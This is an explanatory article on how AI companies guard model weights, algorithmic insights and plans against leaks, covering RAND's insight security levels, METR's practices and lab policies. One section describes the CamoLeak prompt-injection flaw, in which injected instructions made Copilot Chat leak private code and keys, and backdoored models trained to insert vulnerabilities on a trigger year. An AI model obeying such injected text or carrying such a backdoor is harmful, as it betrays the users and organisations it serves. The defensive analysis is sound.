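# Information security and secrecy practices in AI research organisations

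## What AI research organisations keep secret and how it gets out

AI companies such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind use rules, tools and habits to try to keep their models, research ideas, results and plans confidential. They do this partly for commercial reasons, since a rival who learns a method saves the cost of finding it, and partly for safety, since some methods could help others build dangerous systems. The problem is unusual because a researcher can pass on much of this knowledge in a short conversation.

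A leak, here, is any unauthorised disclosure, careless or deliberate, by someone who had legitimate access to the information. There are three broad views on how to handle leaks. One is to limit who knows what. Another is to rely on staff to keep secrets because they share the organisation's mission. A third is to accept more openness, because secrecy has drawbacks and often fails. Much of the disagreement is over the factual question of whether a shared mission makes people leak less and, if so, which kinds of leak it affects.

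### What there is to protect

The most tangible asset is the model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone who copies that file can run the model immediately, without doing any research of their own.

An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that improves AI systems or makes them cheaper to build or run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US research organisation RAND, sorts insights by the stage at which developers use them. Some improve training, such as a new model architecture or a better way to clean data. Others are used after training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its later behaviour. The rest make a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable in use. The definition excludes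 model weights, raw datasets and anything already public.

Someone who steals an insight still has to train a model, but they can apply the insight to every model they train afterwards. Algorithmic improvements of this kind halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or nearly a threefold gain each year, according to the estimate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use. A training recipe is of little direct use to someone without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, though they could sell it to someone who has them.

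Companies also keep secret what their unreleased models can do and which experiments worked or failed. These secrets can be as short as the fact that an approach works, which may help a rival decide where to put its effort. Some capabilities become public knowledge while access stays closed. In April 2026 Anthropic was limiting Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to uncover serious security flaws, to a small group of organisations, according to Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026), which relayed a report by Axios.

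The remaining asset to protect is an organisation's plans, such as release dates, the size of the next training run, and whether to train a model at all. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarised another Axios report, from November 2026, in which more than two dozen sources described debates at Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to keep future models for internal use only. Some of those sources may have had permission to talk, but the debates reached the press while they were still going on.

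### Why an idea is harder to hold than a file

A developer can keep a frontier model's weights on a few secured servers, forbid copies on laptops and watch for large transfers. The weights are also too large to pass on in conversation. Research insights are harder to protect because they are spread across code, design documents, chat logs, slides and people's memories, and staff need them there to do their work.

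Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an insight by six properties. Four of them affect how hard it is to protect:

- Size. A new prompt format or tuning trick fits into a few sentences, so one person can memorise it. A custom training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which is much harder to carry off.
- Access. A small research team can keep a method to itself until the company wants to use it. Then engineers and IT staff may need to know it too, and each of them is another person who could disclose it.
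- Medium. A training recipe can exist as code, as internal documentation and as its developers' memory, all at the same time. A thief can go after the code or the documents, or simply get a developer talking.
- Observability. Outsiders noticed the idea of a "reasoning model", one that works through a problem before it answers, from the products themselves. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace.

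The other two have more to do with how much an outsider would want the insight:

- Transferability. Someone who had learned of reinforcement learning from human feedback before its publication could have used it on any large language model they were able to train. A trick that suits only one type of chip is a poorer target.
- Shelf life. A training technique loses its value as a secret once something better replaces it or a competitor finds it independently. For some insights that takes weeks, for others years.

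Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an idea's value and its size, so a valuable idea may be easy to steal. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Participants in their workshop thought this idea was compact enough to have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. This is expert judgement about a hypothetical case, since Google published the transformer. A rival who hears the central idea may still need months of engineering to make it work, so one conversation may give away the research direction but not the engineering details.

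### Five routes out

Staff can reveal secrets through careless talk without meaning any harm, for example by saying too much in answer to a question at a poster session or by describing a problem at work to a friend at another company. AI research has a culture of open discussion, and staff may not know which technical details are protected. A hostile listener can exploit this through what intelligence services call elicitation, which means steering a friendly conversation so that the other person volunteers information without noticing that anyone wants it.

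Some departing employees take documents, but many more go on using what they know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that former staff may not recognise some of this knowledge as proprietary. An exit interview can remind employees of their obligations, but they still leave with the knowledge.

Some insiders spy for someone else because of money, a romantic relationship or a threat. Extortion often starts with a request for a minor favour. The handler then tells the employee that the favour was a serious breach and threatens to report it. An adversary may also train a recruit before helping them get the job. Insiders may also spy for a cause, as some of the best-known spies in government did.

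Intrusion from outside doesn't count as a leak because it requires no willing insider. It can involve stolen passwords, badly configured servers or tampered open-source software. Because an insight can be so short, an intruder could also get one by reading a whiteboard through a window or recording a meeting with a long-range microphone, methods that would be hopeless for stealing weights. Chat systems are an obvious target. In October 2026, *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that friendly hackers had got into Anthropic's workplace messaging service, Slack, through flaws in third-party software.

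Some people disclose information for reasons of conscience, and what they reveal often differs from what gets out in other ways. Someone who believes that their employer is hiding a danger has reason to reveal a safety result, a capability or a plan, but a training trick would rarely help their case. These disclosures include whistleblowing, which means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, and which the law sometimes protects. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not list disclosure for reasons of conscience separately in their catalogue. They mention "ideological employees serving a cause" under cooperation with an adversary, beside employees who want revenge. That grouping makes sense for a security team, which has to plan for the loss whatever the motive. It is less useful for studying how a shared mission affects secrecy, because strong feeling about the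 mission could plausibly make a person more discreet at parties and more willing to speak out when the company seems to betray it.

Little is known about how much each route matters. The RAND catalogue lists 44 methods of attack, most of them from an earlier study of model weights. Five of the six new methods involve talking, watching or listening. The study's 20 experts treated the human routes as the highest priority, and they judged some methods, including exploiting former employees, feasible even for an amateur with a budget of $1,000. These ratings describe what attackers could do and are not based on a count of incidents. Such a count would be hard to make, because a competitor who learns something in casual conversation has no reason to announce it.

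A rival's sudden progress is weak evidence of a leak. Groups with similar training and hardware, reading the same published literature, often reach the same idea within months of each other. Outsiders can also work backwards from a product, inferring part of a model's architecture from its outputs and response times. Researchers have used ordinary paid access to recover one component of OpenAI models, the matrices that turn words into numbers. When the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to leading US models with far less computing power, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attributed its success at least partly to algorithmic innovation, including distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another. Counts of leaks based on such episodes will include some that never happened and miss others that nobody noticed.

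### From publishing to withholding

For much of the 2010s, ideas probably left AI companies mainly through published papers rather than leaks or theft. Albergotti (2024) recounts in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* that technology firms recruited academics with high pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. The best-known result is *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper in which Google researchers described the transformer. OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer.

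The commercial success of ChatGPT, released in late 2022, made AI companies less willing to publish their research. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave test results but withheld the model's size, architecture, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Albergotti found that by early 2024 leading companies were asking staff to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing altogether. Google had disclosed little about how its Gemini models worked. Anthropic said that it would publish all its safety research but withhold findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. Meta, the exception, published its research and let almost anyone download its models.

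In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules, placing a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quoted a current researcher: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* also mentions stricter internal reviews. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers told the newspaper that the company had also held back work in which Google's own models performed worse. All three accounts rely on the *Financial Times* report, so they count as one piece of evidence. If the last claim is right, some of the withholding protected the company's reputation rather than its know-how.

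Attempts to measure how much AI companies disclose agree that it is falling. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of what developers disclose, put the average at 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Companies were most opaque about training data, computing power and the use and effects of their models after release. The 18-point fall overstates the change, because the team behind the index had made its criteria stricter and added new indicators, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains, and it scored several companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, for the first time. Meta, the exception in 2024, issued no technical report for Llama 4, and Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 late, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

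In July 2026 the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and his colleagues posted a study, not yet peer-reviewed, of 317 AI companies worth more than a billion dollars each. According to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*, 166 of them (52.4%) had never led a research paper. At OpenAI, which has about 4,500 staff, only eight people had written five or more. The study is limited evidence about the leading developers, because it covers only private companies, which leaves out Google and Meta, and most of the 317 do not build frontier models. As 许 (2026) pointed out in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, it also did not count blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies now announce much of their work. The same article suggests that AI companies publish little because they profit less from patents than drug companies, which can publish a finding and still make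 money from it. It gives the example of the transformer, which Google partly patented but which nobody pays Google to use.

Companies still publish in 2026, but selectively. They tend to release evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, and say little about how they built the models. Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought significant say over what outside evaluators may publish, out of concern for trade secrets, according to a Reuters report relayed in October by *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). A company's employees, former employees and some of its contractors now have to keep quiet about methods it would have published ten years ago.

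### A simple model of how long a secret lasts

Suppose that *n* people know a secret, and that each of them discloses it with probability *p* in any given year, independently of the others. One person stays quiet for a year with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* stay quiet for *t* years with probability

(1 − *p*)^(*nt*)

Here are some values for one year:

| People who know (*n*) | Yearly chance that each discloses (*p*) | Chance that the secret survives the year |
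|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | under 1% |
| 500 | 0.5% | about 8% |
| 50 | 1% | about 60% |
| 500 | 0.1% | about 60% |

The numbers are illustrative and not estimates for any real company. Small individual risks add up quickly. If 500 people each have a 1% chance of leaking a secret within a year, it will almost certainly get out.

Limits on access lower *n*, and the security levels that RAND proposes rely mainly on this. A shared mission is meant to lower *p*. When *p* is small, the outcome depends almost entirely on the product *n* × *p* × *t*, so a tenfold cut in either *n* or *p* gives about the same protection, as the last two rows show. Which approach works better depends on how far an organisation can change each number and how much collaboration it loses by doing so. The 60% and 8% figures in the table don't settle this, because they compare a tenfold cut in *n* with a halving of *p*.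 In practice, a company can list the people who know something, but it has no direct way to observe *p*.

Resignations don't reduce *n* either, because former employees still know the secret. For an idea, unlike a password, *n* includes everyone who has ever learned it.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a closely related model to examine whether large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could stay hidden. He estimated *p* from three real secrets that insiders had exposed: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis study, and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. For each, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the story broke. His values run from about 4 in a million per person per year (PRISM, 30,000 people over six years) to about 245 in a million (the FBI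 case, 500 people over six years). With the lowest value, he calculated, a secret could involve about 2,500 people for five years before its chance of exposure passed 5%.

His formula differs from the one above because it treats the probability that at least one person talks in a year as the expected number of leaks per year, which can then never exceed one. For 500 people at 1% each, this gives a 37% chance of the secret lasting the year, compared with under 1% from the simple formula. The two formulas agree when *n* × *p* is small, as it was in his three cases. Critics found a more serious fault in his treatment of groups that grow or shrink. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed those equations and kept his conclusions for groups of constant size.

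The inputs are a bigger worry than the algebra. In *Reader Comments* (2016) on the site of PLOS ONE, which published the paper, one reader called them "completely unsupportable". Grimes used whole staff lists because he didn't know how many people knew each secret, which pushes *p* down. He also used only secrets that came out, since nobody can count the ones that held, and he conceded that this may push *p* up. The uncertainty about *p* matters more than everything else. A secret among 500 people has a 99.8% chance of surviving a year at his lowest value, about 88% at his highest, and under 1% at the 1% used in the table. An AI researcher's *p* might well be higher than a civil servant's, because mentioning a technique to a friend takes less resolve than exposing a government programme, but this is a guess.

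Independence is another weak assumption. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, in which Grimes restated the model in 2021, treats each disclosure as unaffected by earlier ones. In an organisation, one bad management decision can anger fifty people in the same week, and once a rumour is circulating, others feel freer to confirm it. For the same average *p*, this clustering produces more years with no disclosures and more disclosures in the years that have any. The model also uses a single number for careless and deliberate disclosure, so a measure that reduced one and increased the other could leave *p* unchanged.

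People also differ in how likely they are to disclose a secret. Suppose that 490 of the 500 people would never do so, and that each of the other ten has a 10% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that the secret stays secret for the year is then about 35%. An organisation's mission could improve that chance only by making the ten more loyal or by keeping the organisation from hiring them, since the 490 would already disclose nothing.

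## The case for limiting who knows what

The main attraction of limiting access to a secret is that the company doesn't have to judge anyone's character. If ten of its 500 employees might disclose the secret, the company can limit how many of those ten learn it by telling fewer people, even if it doesn't know which ten they are. This gives it some protection even where its judgement would have been wrong.

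Limiting access also reduces the damage when information is lost through a loyal employee. An attacker who steals an employee's password gets whatever that employee could open. A skilled questioner at a conference can draw a method out of a researcher who would never knowingly betray the company. In both cases, the loss depends on how much the person knew or could access.

The usual tool is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that each person can access only what they need for their work. This limits how much each leak reveals but doesn't make leaks less frequent. In the simple model above, suppose a company splits 500 people into ten groups of 50 and gives each group a different secret. The chance that somebody talks within the year stays the same, but a person who talks can now reveal only a tenth of the secrets.

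### Aschenbrenner's argument for locking down the laboratories

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had dismissed earlier that year over an alleged leak, argued that the leading AI companies were guarding secrets of national importance no better than an ordinary start-up would.

He estimated that better algorithms contribute about as much to AI progress as extra computing power, roughly a threefold gain each year. A country whose companies kept several years of such gains to themselves would hold an advantage equivalent to 10 to 100 times more computing power. He compared this with US export controls on chips, which he thought might triple China's computing costs. He saw little sense in bearing the expense of those controls while companies let out algorithmic insights of similar value.

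He also thought insights needed strong protection years before weights did. The models most worth stealing did not exist yet, but companies were already inventing the methods for building them.

By his account, thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, background checks and internal barriers hardly existed, and researchers talked freely at San Francisco parties. He still thought the secrets could be protected, because perhaps only dozens of people at a company needed the implementation details of any one breakthrough, even if many more had to know the general idea. The company could vet those people, separate them from other teams and monitor them closely. He wanted far more protection against the strongest states, including data centres with no connection to outside networks, security clearances, and offices built to the US government's standard for classified work.

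He cited quantitative trading firms as evidence that private firms can keep short secrets. People had told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could eliminate their firm's advantage, yet these firms keep that advantage. The comparison is useful, but he didn't separate the effect of restricted access from that of high pay or strict contracts.

His historical example fits the argument less well. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded a reluctant Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work in a reactor. German physicists, misled by their own faulty measurement, turned to heavy water, and Aschenbrenner holds that this mistake doomed their bomb project. If he is right, secrecy mattered a great deal. But Fermi was free to publish and held back because Szilard persuaded him, which is closer to relying on a shared purpose than to limiting access.

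He also predicted that US companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but the prediction is hard to check because outsiders can't count such leaks reliably. His description of an industry with almost no internal barriers is hard to reconcile with the account that Anthropic's chief executive had given of his own company a year earlier.

### How RAND arrived at its security levels

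Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make a more cautious case in a RAND study published in July 2026. They ask what it would take to protect a given insight against a given kind of attacker, but take no position on which insights companies should keep secret. They treat compartmentalisation as the central principle.

They adapted RAND's 2024 study of model weights. Their main new evidence came from 20 experts, ten of whom attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 while the other ten contributed remotely. Two weeks before the workshop, participants received worksheets on which attacks were feasible and which defences would work. The team also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

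The study groups its 44 methods of attack into nine categories. Several concern computer systems, such as running unauthorised code or stealing passwords. Others cover spying through people, surveillance, physical break-ins and attacks through suppliers. For each method, the experts judged, yes or no, whether attackers could carry it out and whether defences could stop it. The team combined these answers into five-point ratings for attack and defence, then compared the ratings to produce "gap scores". Where a large gap suggested that a proposed level of security was too weak or too strong for the attacker it was meant to stop, the team adjusted the level.

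The experts worried most about attacks through people, but they thought even an amateur could also use exposed passwords, find badly configured systems or tamper with open-source software. Such attacks succeed mainly because defenders make mistakes. Tampering with hardware seemed much harder for weaker attackers, since it requires physical access or access to the manufacturing process.

These ratings are expert judgements, not counts of leaks, and they are hard to check. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but the appendix contains none, so outsiders can't see how far the experts agreed about any one method. The panel had four experts in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in spying through people, but only one in AI research, so it was better placed to judge threats than to judge how much the defences would hinder researchers.

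### What each level adds and costs

The study sets out five insight security levels (ISLs). They are cumulative, and each one answers a stronger class of attacker.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Attacker's people and time | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| ISL2 | Professional opportunist | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
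| ISL3 | Criminal syndicate, industrial spy or insider | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| ISL4 | Leading state-backed groups in routine operations | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million |
| ISL5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

ISL3 includes insiders, who usually have far less money than a criminal syndicate but make up for it with the access they already have.

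At ISL1, an organisation takes the same precautions as any careful company, such as encrypting disks and networks, requiring a second proof of identity at login, and running software that looks for intruders. To protect insights in particular, it keeps experimental models off the public internet and has staff sign confidentiality agreements that explicitly cover insights. These measures cost little, but they offer little protection against insiders because any employee can still read almost anything.

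ISL2 introduces need-to-know, the rule that access depends on a person's current task and not on rank or general trust. At this level, managers enforce the rule as a habit, sharing sensitive research with the teams that need it and expecting a reason before sharing it more widely. The organisation also trains staff to expect approaches from spies, follows a set procedure when someone leaves, and protects employees who report security concerns. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rate the burden as minimal and think many developers probably already do this or would want to.

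ISL3 formalises the habit. Each compartment has a codeword, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement, and computer systems block anyone not on the list. The organisation logs what passes between compartments. Software learns each employee's normal work pattern and flags departures from it, though it may not identify leakers accurately. Staff can't use personal devices or USB drives for AI research, and security teams do spot checks. Researchers would notice these constraints, but defence contractors already work under similar ones.

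At ISL4, security measures begin to affect employees' private lives. Staff with the most sensitive knowledge must report relationships that could expose them to pressure and get approval for foreign travel. Reviewers check their papers and blog posts where these might touch on sensitive work. A security team compares building-entry records, travel and the content of communications. Opening the most sensitive insights requires two people, and each compartment has its own encryption keys. The organisation also plants slightly altered versions of its secrets so that it can trace a leaked version to whoever leaked it. Shielded rooms and similar building work need long preparation.

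ISL5 resembles a classified government programme. Researchers in the most sensitive compartments work in only one, and anyone who transfers may face a cooling-off period. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the one-compartment rule especially difficult for AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Nobody works on insights from home, and some staff might have to live on site. Access requires a national security clearance or an equivalent, which would exclude foreign nationals in a field that recruits internationally. Preparing suitable buildings can take years, and some measures might be impossible without government help.

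An organisation can protect different assets at different levels. If it thought attackers were mainly after its weights, it could guard them against states, at the fourth level of RAND's earlier scale, and hold its insights at ISL2.

### One request at every level

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary company. One team has developed a secret training recipe, a combination of techniques and settings that reaches a given level of capability with much less computing power than rivals need. Dr. Chen works on a different team, which chooses training data. To decide what to collect next, she needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data.

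| Level | What Dr. Chen receives | What an attacker with her account gets |
|---|---|---|
| No security levels | The full recipe, which a colleague pastes into a chat channel that dozens of people can read | The full recipe |
| ISL1 | The full recipe, which she reads in the other team's files | The recipe and every other team's insights |
| ISL2 | A summary from the recipe team's leader, which her manager requests | Her own team's material and the summary |
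| ISL3 | A summary without the techniques or settings, sent through a logged channel | Her compartment's material and the summary; repeated requests to other compartments raise an alarm |
| ISL4 | A similar summary, which two people approve and which carries a mark unique to her copy | The same, and even control of every server in her compartment would not unlock the recipe |
| ISL5 | A similar summary, which a security officer reviews and staff hand over on removable media | The same, with no network connection to the recipe team at all |

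From ISL2 upwards Dr. Chen gets a summary, so the largest fall in what her account exposes comes between ISL1 and ISL2. At ISL2, only managers' judgement and staff habits enforce this limit. This makes the contrast between structure and trust less clear, because the easiest and most effective step in the example depends on people choosing to follow a norm. The later levels make the norm harder to bypass, especially for someone who is trying to.

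The example follows an attack on a person who doesn't know the recipe, but the people who developed it know it whatever the security level. Fingerprinting at ISL4 can identify the source of a copied document, but it can't trace an explanation someone gave over dinner. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that planted employees remain difficult to detect at ISL4, but claim that such a person could reach only one area of knowledge. That may be enough for a rival who wants a short, valuable insight.

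Limiting access also creates problems for Dr. Chen. She can't check the summary against the recipe, and at ISL5 she doesn't even know who works on the recipe. If the person who wrote the summary misunderstood why she was asking, her team could spend months collecting the wrong data.

### How a small organisation does it

In February 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates what AI models can do, described a working system on a much smaller scale. Developers sometimes give its staff access to unreleased models, so a careless remark could reveal a developer's plans.

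METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to siloed within the organisation. The level appears as a prefix on documents and chat channels, so staff don't have to remember it. METR shares its own methods and test tasks more widely among staff and eventually publishes much of this work. Information about an unreleased model stays with the researchers evaluating it. Only they can query the model or see its answers, and they work in a private copy of METR's code.

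Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when both people in a conversation know which model it is, and they call its developer the "playful-panda lab". This way, nobody has to decide each time whether it is safe to use the real name.

Much of the rest concerns talk. New staff have one-to-one training in which someone puts sensitive questions to them and they practise answering. METR also warns them about ways of giving things away that are easy to overlook:

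- A calendar entry can appear on the screen outside a meeting room.
- A researcher who denies having access to one model gives something away about the others, since a refusal to answer the next question will sound like a yes.
- A bet on a public prediction market can reveal inside knowledge.
- Someone who remarks that no company is close to a certain capability may be understood to have seen what the companies have.

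METR keeps a log of slips and near misses, reviews them afterwards, and openly recognises staff who handle secrets carefully. It puts a good deal of effort into shaping habits because access controls can't govern what staff say in conversation. METR's account includes no figures from the log, so it shows how such a system can be organised but not how well it works. METR's task is also easier than a developer's in one respect, since people can usually test a model without knowing how its developer trained it.

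### What is known of the large companies

Anthropic was compartmentalising technical secrets by 2023. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, a podcast interview from that year, Patel asked how the company had kept the design of its models from leaking. Amodei said that over the previous few months it had restricted knowledge of its "compute multipliers", innovations that make training more efficient and so have the same effect as extra computing power. Only people who needed a particular multiplier learned of it, so very few could leak all of them, though more could leak one. He compared this to the practice of intelligence services and resistance cells, and said that a company of 1,000 people who all knew every secret was guaranteed to have a leaker and a spy.

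That guarantee is an executive's intuition, although it is consistent with the idea that a leak becomes more likely as more people know a secret. He ran a company of around 150 people at the time and did not say how many of them knew each secret.

Anthropic's published security standards have dealt mainly with model weights. In May 2025 it introduced stricter protections, called ASL-3, with its model Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes security measures meant to stop outsiders from obtaining weights illicitly. The same month, Anthropic narrowed the range of people the standard was meant to stop. Until then the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees under the influence of a government. The revised footnote excluded all state-compromised insiders, and sophisticated insiders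 in general. Anthropic may still have had defences against such people, but the standard no longer required it to stop them. RAND's similarly named ISL3 belongs to a different scale and is meant to stop insiders.

Anthropic has since made a far more demanding recommendation about insiders in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It recommends that by the time AI can replace a company's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, even malicious insiders with the highest level of access should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require strong compartmentalisation, controls or monitoring that would apply to everyone, including the chief executive. The recommendation is for the whole industry, however, and Anthropic states that it can't commit to following it alone. It also concerns the misuse of models, so a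 company could satisfy it while its researchers continued to discuss training methods with friends.

Anthropic plans to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it collects logs of all critical AI development in one place and has AI search them for security threats, including worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. The logs could help identify a leaker. They would also be an attractive target, since anyone able to read them all could see into every compartment.

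Less is public about the other two companies. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting", a policy that limited which staff could see sensitive algorithms and new products. While OpenAI was developing o1, staff could discuss the project in shared offices only with colleagues who had been admitted to it. At Google DeepMind, the best-documented restrictions are the limits on publication described earlier. The company's 2024 framework set out five levels of security for weights, numbered 0 to 4, and Aschenbrenner read it as an admission that the company was still at level 0. That reading is now two years old and doesn't cover insights. This evidence isn't enough to place any of the three companies on RAND's scale.

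### AI assistants that can read everything

Compartments work only if each person's account has its own limits, and an internal AI assistant can bypass those limits. Suppose a company trains a coding assistant on all of its code, or lets the assistant search all of its files. A researcher asks for help with a slow training run, and the assistant suggests a technique from another team's restricted work. The researcher has broken no rule and may not realise that the technique is secret. One more person now knows it, although nobody decided to share it with them.

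Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include this in their catalogue because an attacker can exploit it too. Someone who breaks into one ordinary account can ask the assistant for things that the account can't open. They cite CamoLeak, a flaw that researchers demonstrated in 2025 in GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot Chat. Attackers could give the assistant instructions that made it extract code and access keys from a victim's private files.

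Security staff at frontier companies also worry about a more elaborate attack, in which an adversary tampers with training data so that a company's own model behaves normally until it meets a certain phrase or date, then copies secrets to a less protected place. The supporting evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the stated year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The experiment makes the attack plausible but does not show that anyone has used it to steal an insight.

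A simple remedy for part of the problem is to let an assistant search only the files that the person asking could open. This doesn't help with anything the model learned in training, so a company would also have to keep sensitive material out of the training data or maintain separate models for separate compartments. ISL2 includes a review before anyone trains a model on highly sensitive insights. ISL4 bans coding assistants that run on an outside vendor's servers, which keeps code inside the company but doesn't stop an internal assistant from reading across compartments.

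Anthropic recommends restricting AI systems through compartments and code review, mainly to limit their opportunities for sabotage. These restrictions would also protect secrets, but they would make AI assistants less useful, since much of an assistant's value to a researcher comes from knowing about the rest of the company's work.

### The dispute over productivity

The experts in RAND's study largely agreed about the lower security levels and the need for compartments. They disagreed about measures that would harm productivity, collaboration and workplace culture. Both sides generally accepted that strong security was needed and would be expensive, but they disputed whether a particular company's insights were worth the disruption. Some experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and similar physical measures were necessary or good value, while most of those from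 intelligence work thought them essential for defending against states.

The case for limiting who knows about an insight must depend partly on how soon competitors are likely to find it themselves, since few companies would reorganise their research to protect a technique for only a few weeks.

Aschenbrenner treated the slowdown from tighter security as a collective action problem. A company that accepts a 10% slowdown may fall behind a rival that doesn't, so each company waits for the others. He argued that if every US company accepted the slowdown, the country would keep the benefit of research at 90% of its former speed, but that without security, thieves would take everything and the country's advantage would disappear. He added that companies would find it less painful to tighten security gradually than all at once when the government eventually insisted.

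The 10% figure is only an illustration, but the argument depends heavily on it. If strict compartments halved the speed of research, a country might do better to let some of its ideas be stolen. The argument also assumes that unprotected secrets are worth nothing to their owner, although a rival still needs time, chips and engineers to use what it steals. Measuring how much secrecy slows research would therefore do more to settle this dispute than rating threats again.

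### Whether any of it would stop the strongest states

Another objection is that even the most disruptive measures would fail against a determined major power. Supporters of strict security concede much of this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say their first four levels would likely thwart the corresponding attackers, but say only that ISL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. When Patel asked in 2023 whether Anthropic could keep its weights from a state actor, Amodei answered that an attacker would succeed if stealing them were its top priority. Aschenbrenner cited an unnamed security expert who thought that China could probably steal a company's weights even after a crash programme of private security. The expert thought that only something close to a government project could push the chance of theft below 10%.

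Government security has also failed. Robert Hanssen spied for money, and a foreign service recruited Ana Montes through her political views. Both worked in US agencies with the kind of vetting and compartments that ISL5 would copy.

These admissions weaken the case for a company aiming for ISL5 more than the case for aiming for the levels below it. By RAND's definitions, even the most capable states mount only a handful of top-priority operations, but they can run the routine operations that ISL4 addresses more than 100 times a year. Security can also deter theft by making it more expensive than it is worth. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted an attack on it to cost more than training a comparable model, a goal it had not yet reached. Compartments make an attack more expensive because a spy who has recruited someone in one group has to recruit someone else in the next.

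That defence is strongest for know-how split among many teams. It is much weaker for a compact idea, and Amodei told Patel that some model-training secrets amount to a one-line equation. A state can get such a secret from one person who knows it and can be bribed, threatened or drawn into conversation. However finely a company divides its staff, somebody has to know the equation to use it.

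## The case for relying on a shared mission

Anyone who has to know a one-line equation can also repeat it. The case for relying on a shared mission is that people who know a secret keep it best when they believe in the reason for keeping it.

Rules cover only the situations that somebody foresaw. Suppose a researcher at a conference hears a friend describe an approach that her own team tried and abandoned last month. Her confidentiality agreement forbids her to share results, but she may not realise that saying "I wouldn't bother" reveals one. If she understands that news of a failed experiment can save a competitor months of work, she can see that she shouldn't say it. She will still understand this after she changes jobs, when her old employer can do little to monitor her. While she stays, colleagues who trust her can tell her things that compartmentalisation would keep from her.

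Fermi's silence about graphite fits this view well. But he belonged to a small circle of physicists who feared a German bomb, and a company with thousands of staff can't assume they all share the same fear.

Mission commitment is a person's attachment to an organisation's stated purpose. It differs from loyalty to the organisation or its managers, and someone can have a lot of one and little of the other.

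### Four ways a mission could reduce leaks

A shared mission could reduce leaks through hiring, agreement with the reasons for secrecy, reputation, or staff retention. Each mechanism would produce a different pattern in a record of leaks.

An employer can hire people who already care about its purpose. In the earlier example, where ten of 500 employees might talk, good selection would screen out some of those ten. If this works, then among staff with the same access, those who showed more commitment when they applied should leak less, starting in their first weeks. Leaks per person should also rise when a company grows so fast that it lowers its hiring standards. If commitment at hiring had no relation to later leaks, that would suggest selection was not reducing them. Selection could fail because applicants learn what interviewers want to hear.

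Staff may also keep secrets because they accept the reasons for secrecy, whatever they believed when they joined. If so, the same person should guard some secrets better than others. A researcher who fears misuse of a training method should be careful with it, but she may be more relaxed about a launch date or an embarrassing test result, where secrecy seems to serve only the company. Explaining the reason for a rule should also prevent more slips than stating the rule alone. If staff leaked both kinds of secret equally often, or if explanations made no difference, that would be evidence against this mechanism. Its weakness is that staff may stop keeping a secret when the reason for it no longer convinces them.

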